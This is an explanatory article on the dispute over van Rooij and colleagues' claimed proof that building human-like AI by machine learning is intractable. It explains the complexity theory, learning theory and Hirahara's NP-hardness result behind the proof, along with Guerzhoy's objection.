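# Claimed proofs that AI built by machine learning needs exponential resources, and the dispute over them

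## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of producing a computer program from examples instead of writing it by hand. A training procedure takes inputs paired with the desired outputs and searches for a program that reproduces those pairs and, ideally, also handles new inputs. Most current AI systems are made this way, and several of the companies behind them hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of mental work that people can. Those who doubt that more data and computing power will lead to AGI usually point to the failures of existing systems, but a few have tried to prove mathematically that the effort cannot succeed.

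In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced such a proof. They wrote that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so AI systems built in the short run, meaning the next few decades or so, are "at best decoys". A decoy is a system that looks like a mind, and may well fool its users, but behaves differently from a person when tested carefully.

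Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and their four co-authors work in neuroscience, logic, computer science and philosophy. The six authors worry mainly about cognitive science itself. Some psychologists now treat AI systems as models of human thought, or even as replacements for human participants in experiments, and the six think this makes the science worse. The first half of their paper presents the proof, which is meant to refute the assumption that engineers can build a mind. In the second half, they argue for using ideas from computing to reason about cognition without trying to build it.

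### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

Van Rooij and colleagues begin by accepting computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation. If that view is right, a program that behaves like a human being exists, at least as a mathematical object. The program that people's own minds run would qualify, as would many others that differ from it in detail. They also concede that such a program could be fast, but deny that anyone can find one in practice by learning from data.

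A solution can exist and still be impractical to find. A combination lock with a key of 100 binary digits opens at once for anyone who has the key, but someone without the key or any clue to it may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. In the paper, a problem is computable if an algorithm for it can exist, and tractable if an algorithm can exist that solves it in a realistic amount of time. The authors accuse the AI industry of assuming that a problem is tractable because it is computable.

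Other critics do not make this concession. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model of the kind we can make will capture, with or without computers. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such claims by the limit they invoke: a task may be uncomputable, so that no program performs it; it may be computable but intractable, so that every program for it is too slow; or a fast program may exist that no learner can find from a feasible amount of data. He puts van Rooij and colleagues in the last group. This fits what they grant, since they use "intractable" to describe the search for the program, and running it may be quick.

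To isolate the difficulty of the search, the authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who faces no practical obstacles. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of human behaviour, which the paper writes as a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation (say, a conversation up to a certain point) with a behaviour (a remark that a person might make next). The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. She may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and she knows that a program meeting her requirements exists. Her method needs only a small chance of producing a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The authors call this task AI-by-Learning, and they call the statement that it is intractable the Ingenia Theorem. They argue that if Dr. Ingenia cannot succeed under these conditions, real engineers working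 with messy data scraped from the internet face an even harder problem.

They draw two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that nobody is entitled to call AGI inevitable, since a search is bound to succeed in practice only if someone has a procedure that finds the object in a realistic time. This needs very little mathematics, and even their chief critic agrees that no proof of inevitability exists. The stronger conclusion is that any system built in the coming decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it such as language or reasoning. They add that building the capacities one by one would not help, because an engineer who could quickly build all the parts and quickly join them could quickly build the whole. This argument only rules out having fast methods for both the parts and the joining, and it would still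 hold if every part were easy to learn and only the joining were hard. For single capacities they therefore rely on a separate premise, that each is already as open-ended as cognition in general.

### From "intractable" to "impossible"

Van Rooij and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in 2023 and last edited it in June 2024. The peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published it on 27 September 2024. Press coverage replaced the technical word with a simpler one. The Dutch-language trade magazine Computable reported that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "onmogelijk" (impossible) and that there will never be enough computing power to do it by machine learning.

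The magazine attributed "impossible" to van Rooij herself, and the remark about computing power to Guest, who added that we would use up our natural resources long before getting close. Van Rooij also explained in the article that something can be possible in principle but not achievable. One reader who noticed this distinction wrote to the Humanist Discussion Group, an academic mailing list, in a post headed *AI and ML*. The reader first described the result as showing that basing AGI on machine learning is inherently impossible, then corrected this to the paper's own formula, "possible in principle but provably infeasible". The reader reported finding no fault in the proof, but admitted to not being a specialist in complexity theory.

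Michael Guerzhoy, a specialist at the University of Toronto, objected within seven weeks, in a reply dated 12 November 2024. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), he argued that the proof concerns arbitrary distributions and not the distribution of human behaviour. The journal that had published the original paper accepted the reply, and Guerzhoy's Princeton University profile page lists it as a peer-reviewed 2026 article in press. The title listed there puts "AGI" in quotation marks and ends in "is Impossible" instead of "is Intractable", so the looser word now appears in the technical exchange too.

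The original authors have not softened their position in public. In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest published an article warning psychologists against replacing their own thinking with AI. In Radboud University's press release for the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", even if companies keep spending "astronomical levels of resources". The earlier wording was "within the next few decades or so" rather than "never".

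### What "intractable" means

The proof belongs to computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Size usually means n, the length of the input written as a string of zeros and ones. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has n = 100. In the disputed paper, n is the maximum length of the string that encodes a situation, so a larger n means a richer situation.

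Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it resembles 2ⁿ. The two are hard to tell apart for small inputs. The times below assume a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | 125 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
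| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster machines barely help with exponential growth. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle inputs only about ten bits longer in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Some methods fall between polynomial and exponential growth. One that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is superpolynomial, meaning that it eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but at n = 100 it would need about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or five and a half hours on the same machine. The main distinction in complexity theory is between tractable problems, which some method can solve in polynomial time, and intractable problems, which no method can. A problem of the second kind is called intractable whether the best method needs hours at n = 100 or trillions of years.

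Whether a problem counts as tractable depends on the worst case. A method solves a problem in polynomial time only if it meets the time limit on every possible input, and one family of hard inputs is enough to make the problem intractable. One example is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. For the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 and the target 9, the answer is yes, because 4 + 5 = 9. A program that tries every selection from a list of 100 numbers faces 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and nobody knows a method that runs in polynomial time on all lists. But if every number is below 1,000, no total can exceed 100,000, and a program can go through the list and record which totals it can reach. That takes some ten million steps, or about a hundredth of a second. This method is impractical for numbers with very many digits, because the table of totals would be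 astronomically large. A shopkeeper who asks the question about prices may therefore never meet a hard case, even though mathematicians believe the general problem is hard.

A worst-case theorem therefore does not show how hard the typical case is, meaning how well a method does on inputs from a particular source. Guerzhoy names this gap as one of the usual reasons why sceptical arguments about AI remain far from proofs, even when stated formally.

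P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a method can check in polynomial time. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". The question about the list and the target is in NP, since anyone given the right selection can verify it by addition. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity weblog, describes P = NP as the notion that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". Most researchers think this is false, but nobody has proved that it is.

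A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Such a problem is therefore intractable if P and NP differ. The question about the list is NP-hard. AI-by-Learning asks for a program instead of a yes or no, but the same idea applies. The claim is that anyone who could quickly find the program could quickly answer every question in NP.

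A learner depends on chance, at least in which examples it draws, so the relevant class is BPP, short for "bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time". It contains the questions that some method using coin flips can answer in polynomial time, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each input. Running the method 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in a thousand. To exclude fast learners that use randomness, one has to assume that some problems in NP lie outside BPP, which is a slightly stronger assumption than that P and NP differ. Guerzhoy describes both assumptions as widely believed and unproven. Doubting them is not a promising way to attack the Ingenia Theorem, since much else in computer science also depends on them.

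The usual way to show that a new problem is NP-hard is by reduction, which almost always means showing that a fast method for the new problem would also solve an old one already known to be NP-hard. For example, the old problem might be whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and the new one whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. A fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one, because it could check whether some of the numbers add up to half the total. (If the total is odd, equal division is impossible.) Since the old problem is NP-hard, the new one must be too.

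This argument works only if the supposed method can handle the inputs that the reduction feeds to it. A method that works only for numbers below 1,000 would be no use for dividing lists of very long numbers, so the hardness of equal division does not rule out such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues argue in the same way. They show that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. Guerzhoy disagrees with them about which inputs their supposed learner must be able to handle.

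### The steps from the theorem to the headline

Anyone who wants to conclude from the Ingenia Theorem that today's methods will not lead to human-like AI has to accept four things.

1. The theorem is valid. Given the standard assumptions, no learner that runs in polynomial time solves AI-by-Learning as the paper formally defines it.

2. The distribution D in the theorem is human behaviour. If D may be any distribution at all, the theorem concerns learning in general, and someone still has to show that the examples people generate are among the hard ones. Guerzhoy says that the proof can go through for arbitrary distributions and denies that it reaches the human one.

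3. "Intractable" means astronomical amounts of time and data. The authors write that scaling up to situations of human-level complexity will "necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources", and they count the number of examples among those resources as well as the computing time.

4. Existing systems fall under the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that developers must have used either a tractable procedure or an intractable one that they cut short, so that the resulting systems miss even Dr. Ingenia's low bar and fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately".

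## How many examples a learner needs

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that learning human behaviour would take astronomical amounts of both data and computing time. Learning theory treats these two requirements separately. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy, regardless of how long it takes to compute an answer. The basic results about sample complexity require only counting and elementary probability.

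### Learning by memorising

The simplest learner stores every example. When a new input matches a stored one, it repeats the answer that came with it, and otherwise it gives a fixed answer, such as "no". This learner makes no mistakes on the examples it has stored, but it may do no better than a coin toss on anything else. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a newcomer to an island who has to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty. Half of all papayas there are tasty, and colour and softness vary continuously, so no two papayas are exactly alike. A learner that only memorises calls every new papaya bad and is wrong half the time, no matter how many it has tried.

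If the number of possible inputs is finite, a learner can eventually memorise the answer for each one, but the table of answers can be far too big to fill. Suppose each input consists of the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, an example from Read the Sequences' *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay on why no learner can consider every possible concept. Each input fits into five bytes, but there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. A concept here is a way of sorting all the inputs into "yes" and "no", so there are 2^(2⁴⁰) concepts, a number with about 331 billion digits. Each example gives the answer for one input and halves the number of concepts that remain possible. A learner that starts with all of them must therefore see all 2⁴⁰ inputs before only one concept is left.

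Language produces even larger tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table that records which word tends to follow every run of five words has 50,000⁵ rows, about 3 × 10²³. Ten trillion words of text could fill at most one row in 30 billion. Each further word of context multiplies the number of rows by 50,000, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the context. Many early language models were based on counts of short word sequences, known as n-grams, and had to keep the sequences short because of this growth. The intuition that learning human behaviour must take exponential amounts of data comes from tables like this one.

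Even a memoriser does not always need to fill its table. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) considered an urn containing very many marbles of S different types, in unknown proportions. He proved that 2h(S + ln h) random draws are enough to find, with probability above 1 − 1/h, types that together make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn. For 1,000 types and h = 100, that is about 201,000 draws, however many marbles there are. So if only 1,000 of the trillion possible inputs ever occurred, a memoriser would cover 99% of what it meets after about 201,000 examples. But almost any conversation longer than a few sentences is new, so a learner of human behaviour has to respond well to situations it has never seen.

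### A guarantee for a limited set of programs

A learner can draw conclusions about unseen inputs if it considers only some of the possible classifications. It might consider only rules that require a "yes" to some of the 40 questions, require a "no" to others and ignore the rest. There are 3⁴⁰ + 1 such rules, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ (the extra one rejects every input). If each example rules out half of the remaining rules, 64 examples leave only one. A learner's hypothesis class, H, is the set of functions or programs from which it may choose.

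Random examples may be less helpful than that. If the source keeps producing nearly identical inputs, many rules will still fit the examples, because they differ only on inputs that rarely come up. For the same reason, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Valiant therefore defined learning with two allowances. The learned program may have a small error rate α, which is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new input from the same source. The learner may also fail to reach that error rate with a small probability β, since it can draw an unlucky set of examples. (Valiant used one number for both.) The field now calls this probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. Valiant's definition is distribution-free, meaning the learner has to succeed whatever distribution D the examples come from. He also required the learner to run in polynomial time.

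A short calculation, which ignores running time, shows how many examples are enough. Assume H is finite and some program in it classifies every input from D correctly. The learner draws m independent examples and picks any program in H that agrees with all of them.

1. Call a program bad if its error rate is above α. A bad program agrees with a single random example with probability less than 1 − α, and with all m examples with probability less than (1 − α)ᵐ. This is at most e^(−αm).

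2. H contains at most |H| bad programs. The chance that at least one of them survives all m examples is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| × e^(−αm).

3. The learner can go wrong only if a bad program survives. To keep that chance at or below β, it is enough that |H| × e^(−αm) ≤ β. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/β)) / α.

These steps hold for any D. The number of examples depends on the size of H only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of candidate programs only doubles the first term. For example, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits, but with α = β = 0.01, about 69,800 examples are enough. A learner that finds any such program consistent with that many random examples can be 99% sure that the program will be right on at least 99% of new inputs. Halving the error rate doubles the number of examples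 needed, but reducing the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 900.

| Hypothesis class | Number of members | Examples that suffice (α = β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Require-or-ignore rules on 40 questions | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 4,900 |
| Programs of at most 1,000 bits | about 2 × 10³⁰¹ | about 69,800 |
| All functions on 40 bits | 2^(2⁴⁰) | about 76 trillion |

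The formula gives a useless answer for the class of all functions, since 76 trillion examples is about 70 times the number of inputs. The class of short programs is also enormous, but a modest number of examples is enough for it because singling out one short program takes at most 1,000 bits of information, while singling out an arbitrary function takes 2⁴⁰ bits.

The calculation assumed that some program in H is perfect. No program will match human behaviour exactly, if only because two people may respond differently to the same situation. The learner can instead pick the program that makes the fewest errors on the examples, and the guarantee is then that this program's error rate is within α of the lowest in H. The standard bound then has α² in place of α, and the number of examples needed for programs of 1,000 bits rises by a factor of 200, to about 14 million. The number still grows in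 proportion to the length of the program. Neither guarantee is useful if every program in H has a high error rate.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting programs only works if H is finite, but an infinite class can also be easy to learn. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" for a man. They define it as a range of heights and a range of weights, which form a rectangle on a chart of height against weight. There are infinitely many possible rectangles. Their learner draws the smallest rectangle around the men it has seen classed as medium, so all its errors lie in the gap between this rectangle and the true one. They imagine a strip with probability α/4 along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle. Once the sample includes a man from every strip, the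 gap has a probability of at most α. With α = β = 0.01, about 2,400 examples are enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

The number of inputs that a class can classify in every possible way is a better measure than the number of functions in it. Take intervals on a line, where each interval classifies the points inside it as "yes" and the rest as "no". Intervals can produce all four patterns of yes and no on two points, but on three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The largest number of inputs for which a class can produce all patterns is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is two for intervals and four for upright rectangles. Given any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains any that remain. The number of adjustable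 settings does not reliably indicate the VC dimension, since one family of wave-shaped functions has a single setting, the frequency, and an infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension also gives a lower bound, which the earlier calculation did not. Suppose the functions in a class can classify some set of 2m inputs in every possible way. A learner that sees only m of them learns nothing about the others, because every pattern of answers on the rest fits some function in the class. So for some distribution, m examples are too few. More precisely, if d is the VC dimension, a learner needs at least a constant times (d + ln(1/β))/α examples to guarantee success on every distribution. There is also an upper bound of nearly the same form. Building on work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Blumer and colleagues proved that, ignoring limits on computing time, a class is learnable in the distribution-free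 sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

For a finite class H, the VC dimension is at most log₂ |H|, because d inputs have 2ᵈ possible labelings and each needs a different function. Programs of at most 1,000 bits therefore have a VC dimension of at most 1,000. The class of all functions on 40 bits has a VC dimension of 2⁴⁰, so half a trillion examples cannot guarantee success. This lower bound applies to the worst distribution. On an easier one, such as the urn with few types of marble, a learner may need far fewer examples.

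### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

No-free-lunch theorems show that no learner works on every source of examples without a hypothesis class chosen in advance. The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is about yes-or-no classification. It says that for any learner, and any number of examples m less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution D that some function classifies without error, but on which, with probability at least 1/7, the program the learner produces from m examples has an error rate of at least 1/8.

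The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and considers every way of assigning yes or no to them. The learner sees at most m of these inputs, so at least half are unseen. For any unseen input, the assignments can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both give the learner the same examples, so it makes the same prediction, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all assignments, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs. This makes its average error rate at least 1/4, and some assignment must be at least that bad. An average of 1/4 is only possible if the error rate reaches 1/8 at least one time in seven. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the textbook's argument so that a computer can check every step.

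Someone first fixes the learner and the number of examples, and only then looks for a distribution on which that learner fails with that many examples. This order matters because a different learner may do perfectly well on the same distribution. A trivial example is a learner that always outputs the correct function, whatever examples it receives.

An older theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, considers the average case rather than the textbook's worst case. If every possible assignment of answers is equally likely, all learners have the same expected accuracy on unseen inputs. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) includes a version for any number of possible answers. With two answers the expected error rate is 1/2, and with ten it is 9/10, the same as for random guessing. Under this assumption, the answer to each unseen input is in effect a toss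 of a coin or die, so the learner's observations don't help predict it.

Both theorems show that a learner which treats all functions alike cannot generalise. It needs an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes it prefer some functions to others that fit the same examples. Read the Sequences calls learning "nearly all inductive bias" because the learner excludes vastly more concepts before seeing any data than the data ever rule out. Restricting the learner to a hypothesis class is one kind of bias, but the class may exclude the right function. In an example from the same essay, a learner that considers only require-or-ignore rules cannot learn "play tennis if it is sunny or warm", because no rule of that form expresses "or".

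A bias can also be a preference that excludes nothing. A learner may allow programs of any length but favour short ones, and the guarantee then depends on the length of the program it chooses. If it chooses a program with a 1,000-bit description after seeing a million examples, then with 99% confidence the program's error rate on new inputs is less than two percentage points above its error rate on the examples. The learner can measure length in any programming language, as long as it commits to that language before seeing the data. Otherwise it could invent a language in which its chosen program is short.

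Whether such a preference helps depends on what the world is like. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that it usually does help. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all the assignments in Wolpert's average are close to the maximum complexity, since the chance that a random string of bits has a description even 100 bits shorter than itself is below one in 10²⁹. Real data are much simpler. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard image collections far more than random labels would allow.

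They also took tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the columns as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still learned, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy. The researchers conclude that very different tasks share a kind of simplicity that neural networks favour. Their tests support this for ordinary prediction tasks, but do not measure how long a program for human behaviour would have to be, so they do not show how many examples learning that behaviour would take. The no-free-lunch theorems do not give this number either, because they prove that hard distributions exist without identifying any particular source of examples as one.

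### Enough examples and enough time

The bound for finite classes assumed that the learner could pick a program in H that agrees with all its examples, but it did not include the computation needed to find one. For the require-or-ignore rules, that computation is small. The learner starts with every possible requirement, both a "yes" and a "no" to each question, and deletes each one that a positive example violates. The remaining requirements fit all the examples. With 4,900 examples this takes about 200,000 steps, or a fifth of a millisecond at a billion steps a second.

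Nobody knows a comparable method for programs of 1,000 bits. The 69,800 examples contain enough information to identify a good program, but the obvious approach is to try every program, and with about 10³⁰¹ of them that would take far too long. This does not prove that every method is slow. If the programs run quickly, anyone can quickly check a candidate against the examples, so the search would become easy if P equalled NP.

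Cryptography, as Valiant pointed out, nevertheless gives good reason to think that some searches of this kind are hard. A cipher is a function that anyone with the key can compute quickly. If the cipher is good, an attacker who chooses many inputs and sees the encrypted result of each still cannot work out a program that even approximates it. The attacker is a learner with better access to examples than most, so if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Mathematicians have not proved that good ciphers exist, but much of computer security relies on the assumption that they do.

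Predicting a cipher's output still requires few examples. Suppose a learner knows the design of a cipher with a 256-bit key and must predict one bit of its output. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, and the bound for finite classes shows that about 18,200 examples are enough to rule out, with 99% confidence, every key that would be wrong more than 1% of the time. A learner spends at least one step on each example it reads, so any problem that needs exponentially many examples also needs exponential time. The cipher shows that the reverse is false, because thousands of examples can determine the answer to a problem that no known method could solve in the lifetime of the universe.

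## The AI-by-Learning problem and the proof that it is intractable

Dr. Ingenia may draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time to read. To prove that she will still fail, van Rooij and colleagues define her task exactly, as a mathematical problem called AI-by-Learning. They then argue that a fast method for this problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara had already proved to be NP-hard.

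### The formal problem

A situation, s, is a string of n bits. A behaviour, b, is a string of m bits, and B is the set of all 2ᵐ such strings. In each situation s, only some behaviours are human-like, and B_s is the set of those behaviours.

Given: a whole number K and a way of drawing pairs (s, b) from a distribution D.

Task: with probability at least δ(n), find a program A of at most K bits such that, for a new situation s from D,

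Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a new situation with a human-like behaviour. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance level, the score of a program that picks behaviours at random. A simplifying assumption is that the number of human-like behaviours is the same in every situation, so there is a single chance level to beat. If behaviours are 10 bits long, there are 1,024 of them. If 64 of these are human-like in any situation, the chance level is 6.25%, and with a margin ε(n) of 0.05, the program has to produce a human-like behaviour 11.25% of the time.

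The other probability, δ(n), describes the learner and not the program. A learner's output depends on which examples it happens to draw, and it may often produce nothing useful. If δ(n) is 0.01, a learner that fails 99 times out of 100 still counts as a success.

Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but they must remain non-negligible. A function f is non-negligible if, for some fixed power d, f(n) ≥ 1/nᵈ for all sufficiently large n. So 1/n² and any positive constant are allowed, but 1/2ⁿ is not. At n = 100, 1/n² is one in ten thousand, while 1/2ⁿ is less than one in 10³⁰. The theorem is meant to hold for any non-negligible choice of the two functions.

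This is a very low standard. Any member of B_s counts as correct, so the program does not have to produce each behaviour as often as people do. Suppose behaviours are typed remarks and B contains every string of characters up to some length. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so the chance level is almost zero. If the reply "Could you explain that?" suited one conversation in twenty, a program that always gave it would beat chance by about 0.05. A proof that the problem is hard therefore has to use sources of examples for which no stock answer works.

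K limits the length of the program, and the authors compare it to the computer memory available to Dr. Ingenia. If she buys more memory, she faces the same problem with a larger K. Her programming language can express at least feedforward neural networks (in which signals pass in one direction through layers of simple units), logical circuits or finite-state machines. The authors think a language able to express any computation would be more realistic, but they do not insist on it. They also allow the language to contain only programs that run in polynomial time, so that nobody can attribute the difficulty of the search to slow programs.

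### What the authors grant Dr. Ingenia

Dr. Ingenia's examples are unbiased and free of errors, but real developers mostly use text and pictures from the internet, which may include little about situations people seldom write about. Engineers who work with real recordings often do not know who produced a piece of data, what situation prompted it, or where one behaviour ends and the next begins. Since Dr. Ingenia may use any method, the result cannot depend on a weakness of current neural networks. She also knows that a program meeting the low standard exists.

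Computationalism implies that such a program exists, provided K is large enough to hold it. The formal statement above does not mention this guarantee, but the problem needs it. Otherwise, K could be a single bit, and every learner would fail simply because no such program would fit.

The authors infer that their result is a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. This follows only if the formal version is not also harder in some other way. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the retitled version of his reply, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that it is harder, because the learner in the formal version may have to handle sources of examples that have nothing to do with people.

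### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on an older problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that is already known to be hard. The solver receives a whole number k and a way to sample from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, the correct answer for x. D is guaranteed to fall into one of two cases.

1. Perfect: some efficient program M of at most k bits always gives the correct answer, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.

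2. Chance: every program M of at most k bits has Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is an arbitrary constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which case holds.

The last term in the chance case is tiny when n is large. With γ = 1/2 and n = 100, it is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, so no short program is right more than 50.1% of the time. At n = 10,000 it is 1/2¹⁰⁰. It eventually falls below 1/nᵈ for every fixed d, so it is negligible in the sense defined above. (Guerzhoy's reply prints this term as 1/2ⁿ, which leaves the constant unused, but the slip does not affect his argument.) The limit in the chance case also applies to inefficient programs, so a short program could not exceed it even by running for a trillion years.

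The two cases are so far apart that a few hundred samples are enough to tell whether a given candidate program answers perfectly or does no better than coin tosses. But there are about 2ᵏ candidates, and if the first million turn out to be useless, the perfect one may still be among the rest.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe Perfect-vs-Chance as "a somewhat unnatural problem" with "no special connection to human cognition". This is normal for a proof by reduction, which only requires the problem it starts from to be hard.

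### What Hirahara proved

The theorem behind Perfect-vs-Chance settled a question that had been open for about three decades. Around 1990, the computer scientist Ker-I Ko asked whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard. He showed that this could not be established by any proof that would still work if all programs could consult some common outside source of answers in a single step, which includes most proofs in complexity theory. Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), established it with a kind of proof that Ko had not ruled out.

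He begins with a puzzle that can be illustrated with a safe that opens only for certain groups of staff. The rule might be "Ann and Bo together, or Cy together with either Dee or Eli". Such rules use only "and" and "or", so a group that can open the safe can still open it after someone joins. The puzzle is to decide whether some group of at most a given size can open the safe. Two people are enough for this rule, but the puzzle is NP-hard for long rules, and so is even finding a group close to the smallest size.

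Hirahara turns each puzzle of this kind into a source of examples.

1. Give each member of staff a long random key, which stays the same throughout.

2. For each example, toss a coin to choose a secret bit, b. Split the secret into shares, one for each person, in such a way that any group able to open the safe can work out b from its shares, while the shares of any other group reveal nothing about it. If the rule is "Ann and Bo", Ann's share can be another coin toss, and Bo's can be the same as Ann's when b is 0 and the opposite when b is 1. Each share alone is then a random bit, but the two together determine b.

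3. Encrypt each share with its owner's key. If a share is one bit, this means drawing a new random string as long as the key, adding up the bits of the string at the positions where the key has a 1, and flipping the share if the total is odd.

4. The random strings and the encrypted shares together form the input x. The correct answer is b.

A program that contains the keys of a group able to open the safe can decrypt that group's shares and recover b every time. The program's length is roughly the number of people in the group times the length of a key. A program without enough keys can get no information about b, and since b is a coin toss, always giving the same answer would be right only about half the time.

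Most of Hirahara's proof deals with programs that contain no complete keys but might hold partial information about many of them, and shows that this information does not help. If the keys are long enough, a program that is too short to store the keys of some group that can open the safe does almost no better than guessing, no matter how long it runs. So a short perfect program exists if a small group can open the safe, but if only large groups can, every short program has an accuracy near 50%. Anyone who could quickly tell these cases apart could quickly solve the puzzle about the safe, and therefore every problem in NP.

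The solver in this theorem receives a complete description of the procedure that generates the examples, including every key. The solver still has to work out how few of the keys would be enough, which is the original puzzle, so the difficulty does not come from secrecy or a shortage of data.

Hirahara's translation from puzzle to examples is a randomised polynomial-time reduction with one query, meaning that it runs fast, chooses the keys by coin tosses, and queries the supposed solver only once. It has a small chance of drawing bad keys, such as two identical ones. Because the reduction is randomised, a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, but not necessarily one without randomness. The proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable therefore assumes that NP is not contained in BPP.

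His theorem is somewhat stronger than van Rooij and colleagues need. In his version of the chance case, the bound applies even to programs longer than k bits by a factor that grows with n, though more slowly than any fixed power of n. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since proved a stronger hardness result for a related puzzle, in which one choice of people must satisfy many rules at once. They show that finding even a much rougher approximation to the smallest choice is NP-hard.

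### Why the limit on program size matters

The examples in Hirahara's construction are easy to learn if the learner may write a long program. Encrypting a share and recombining the shares both involve only adding bits and checking whether the total is odd, so the correct answer b always depends on whether the sum of certain bits of x is odd or even. As Hirahara points out, a learner can easily find which bits to add by treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together by elimination, as in school algebra. The hard part is deciding whether the resulting rule can be compressed into a short program.

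For example, suppose there are 100 members of staff with keys of 1,000 bits and shares of one bit. Each person contributes 1,001 bits to the input, so x has 100,100 bits, and a rule that says which of them to add takes 100,100 bits to write down. By the bound for finite classes, about seven million examples are enough to give a learner a 99% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 99% of the time. If two people can open the safe, there is also a perfect program of little more than 2,000 bits. If K is near 2,000, the learner has to find out who these two people are, or at least find an equally short program that does the same job. If K is a little above 100,100, it can solve the equations instead.

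An engineer who wanted human-like behaviour would not mind if her program was fifty times as long as the shortest one available. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that every real program has some maximum size and that developers who expect to build AGI assume their methods work for larger and larger K. But giving Dr. Ingenia more memory makes the original examples easy. The theorem still applies at the new limit because other sources of examples have shortest programs that only just fit within it. In each case, the problem is hard because the limit is close to the length of the shortest program that works.

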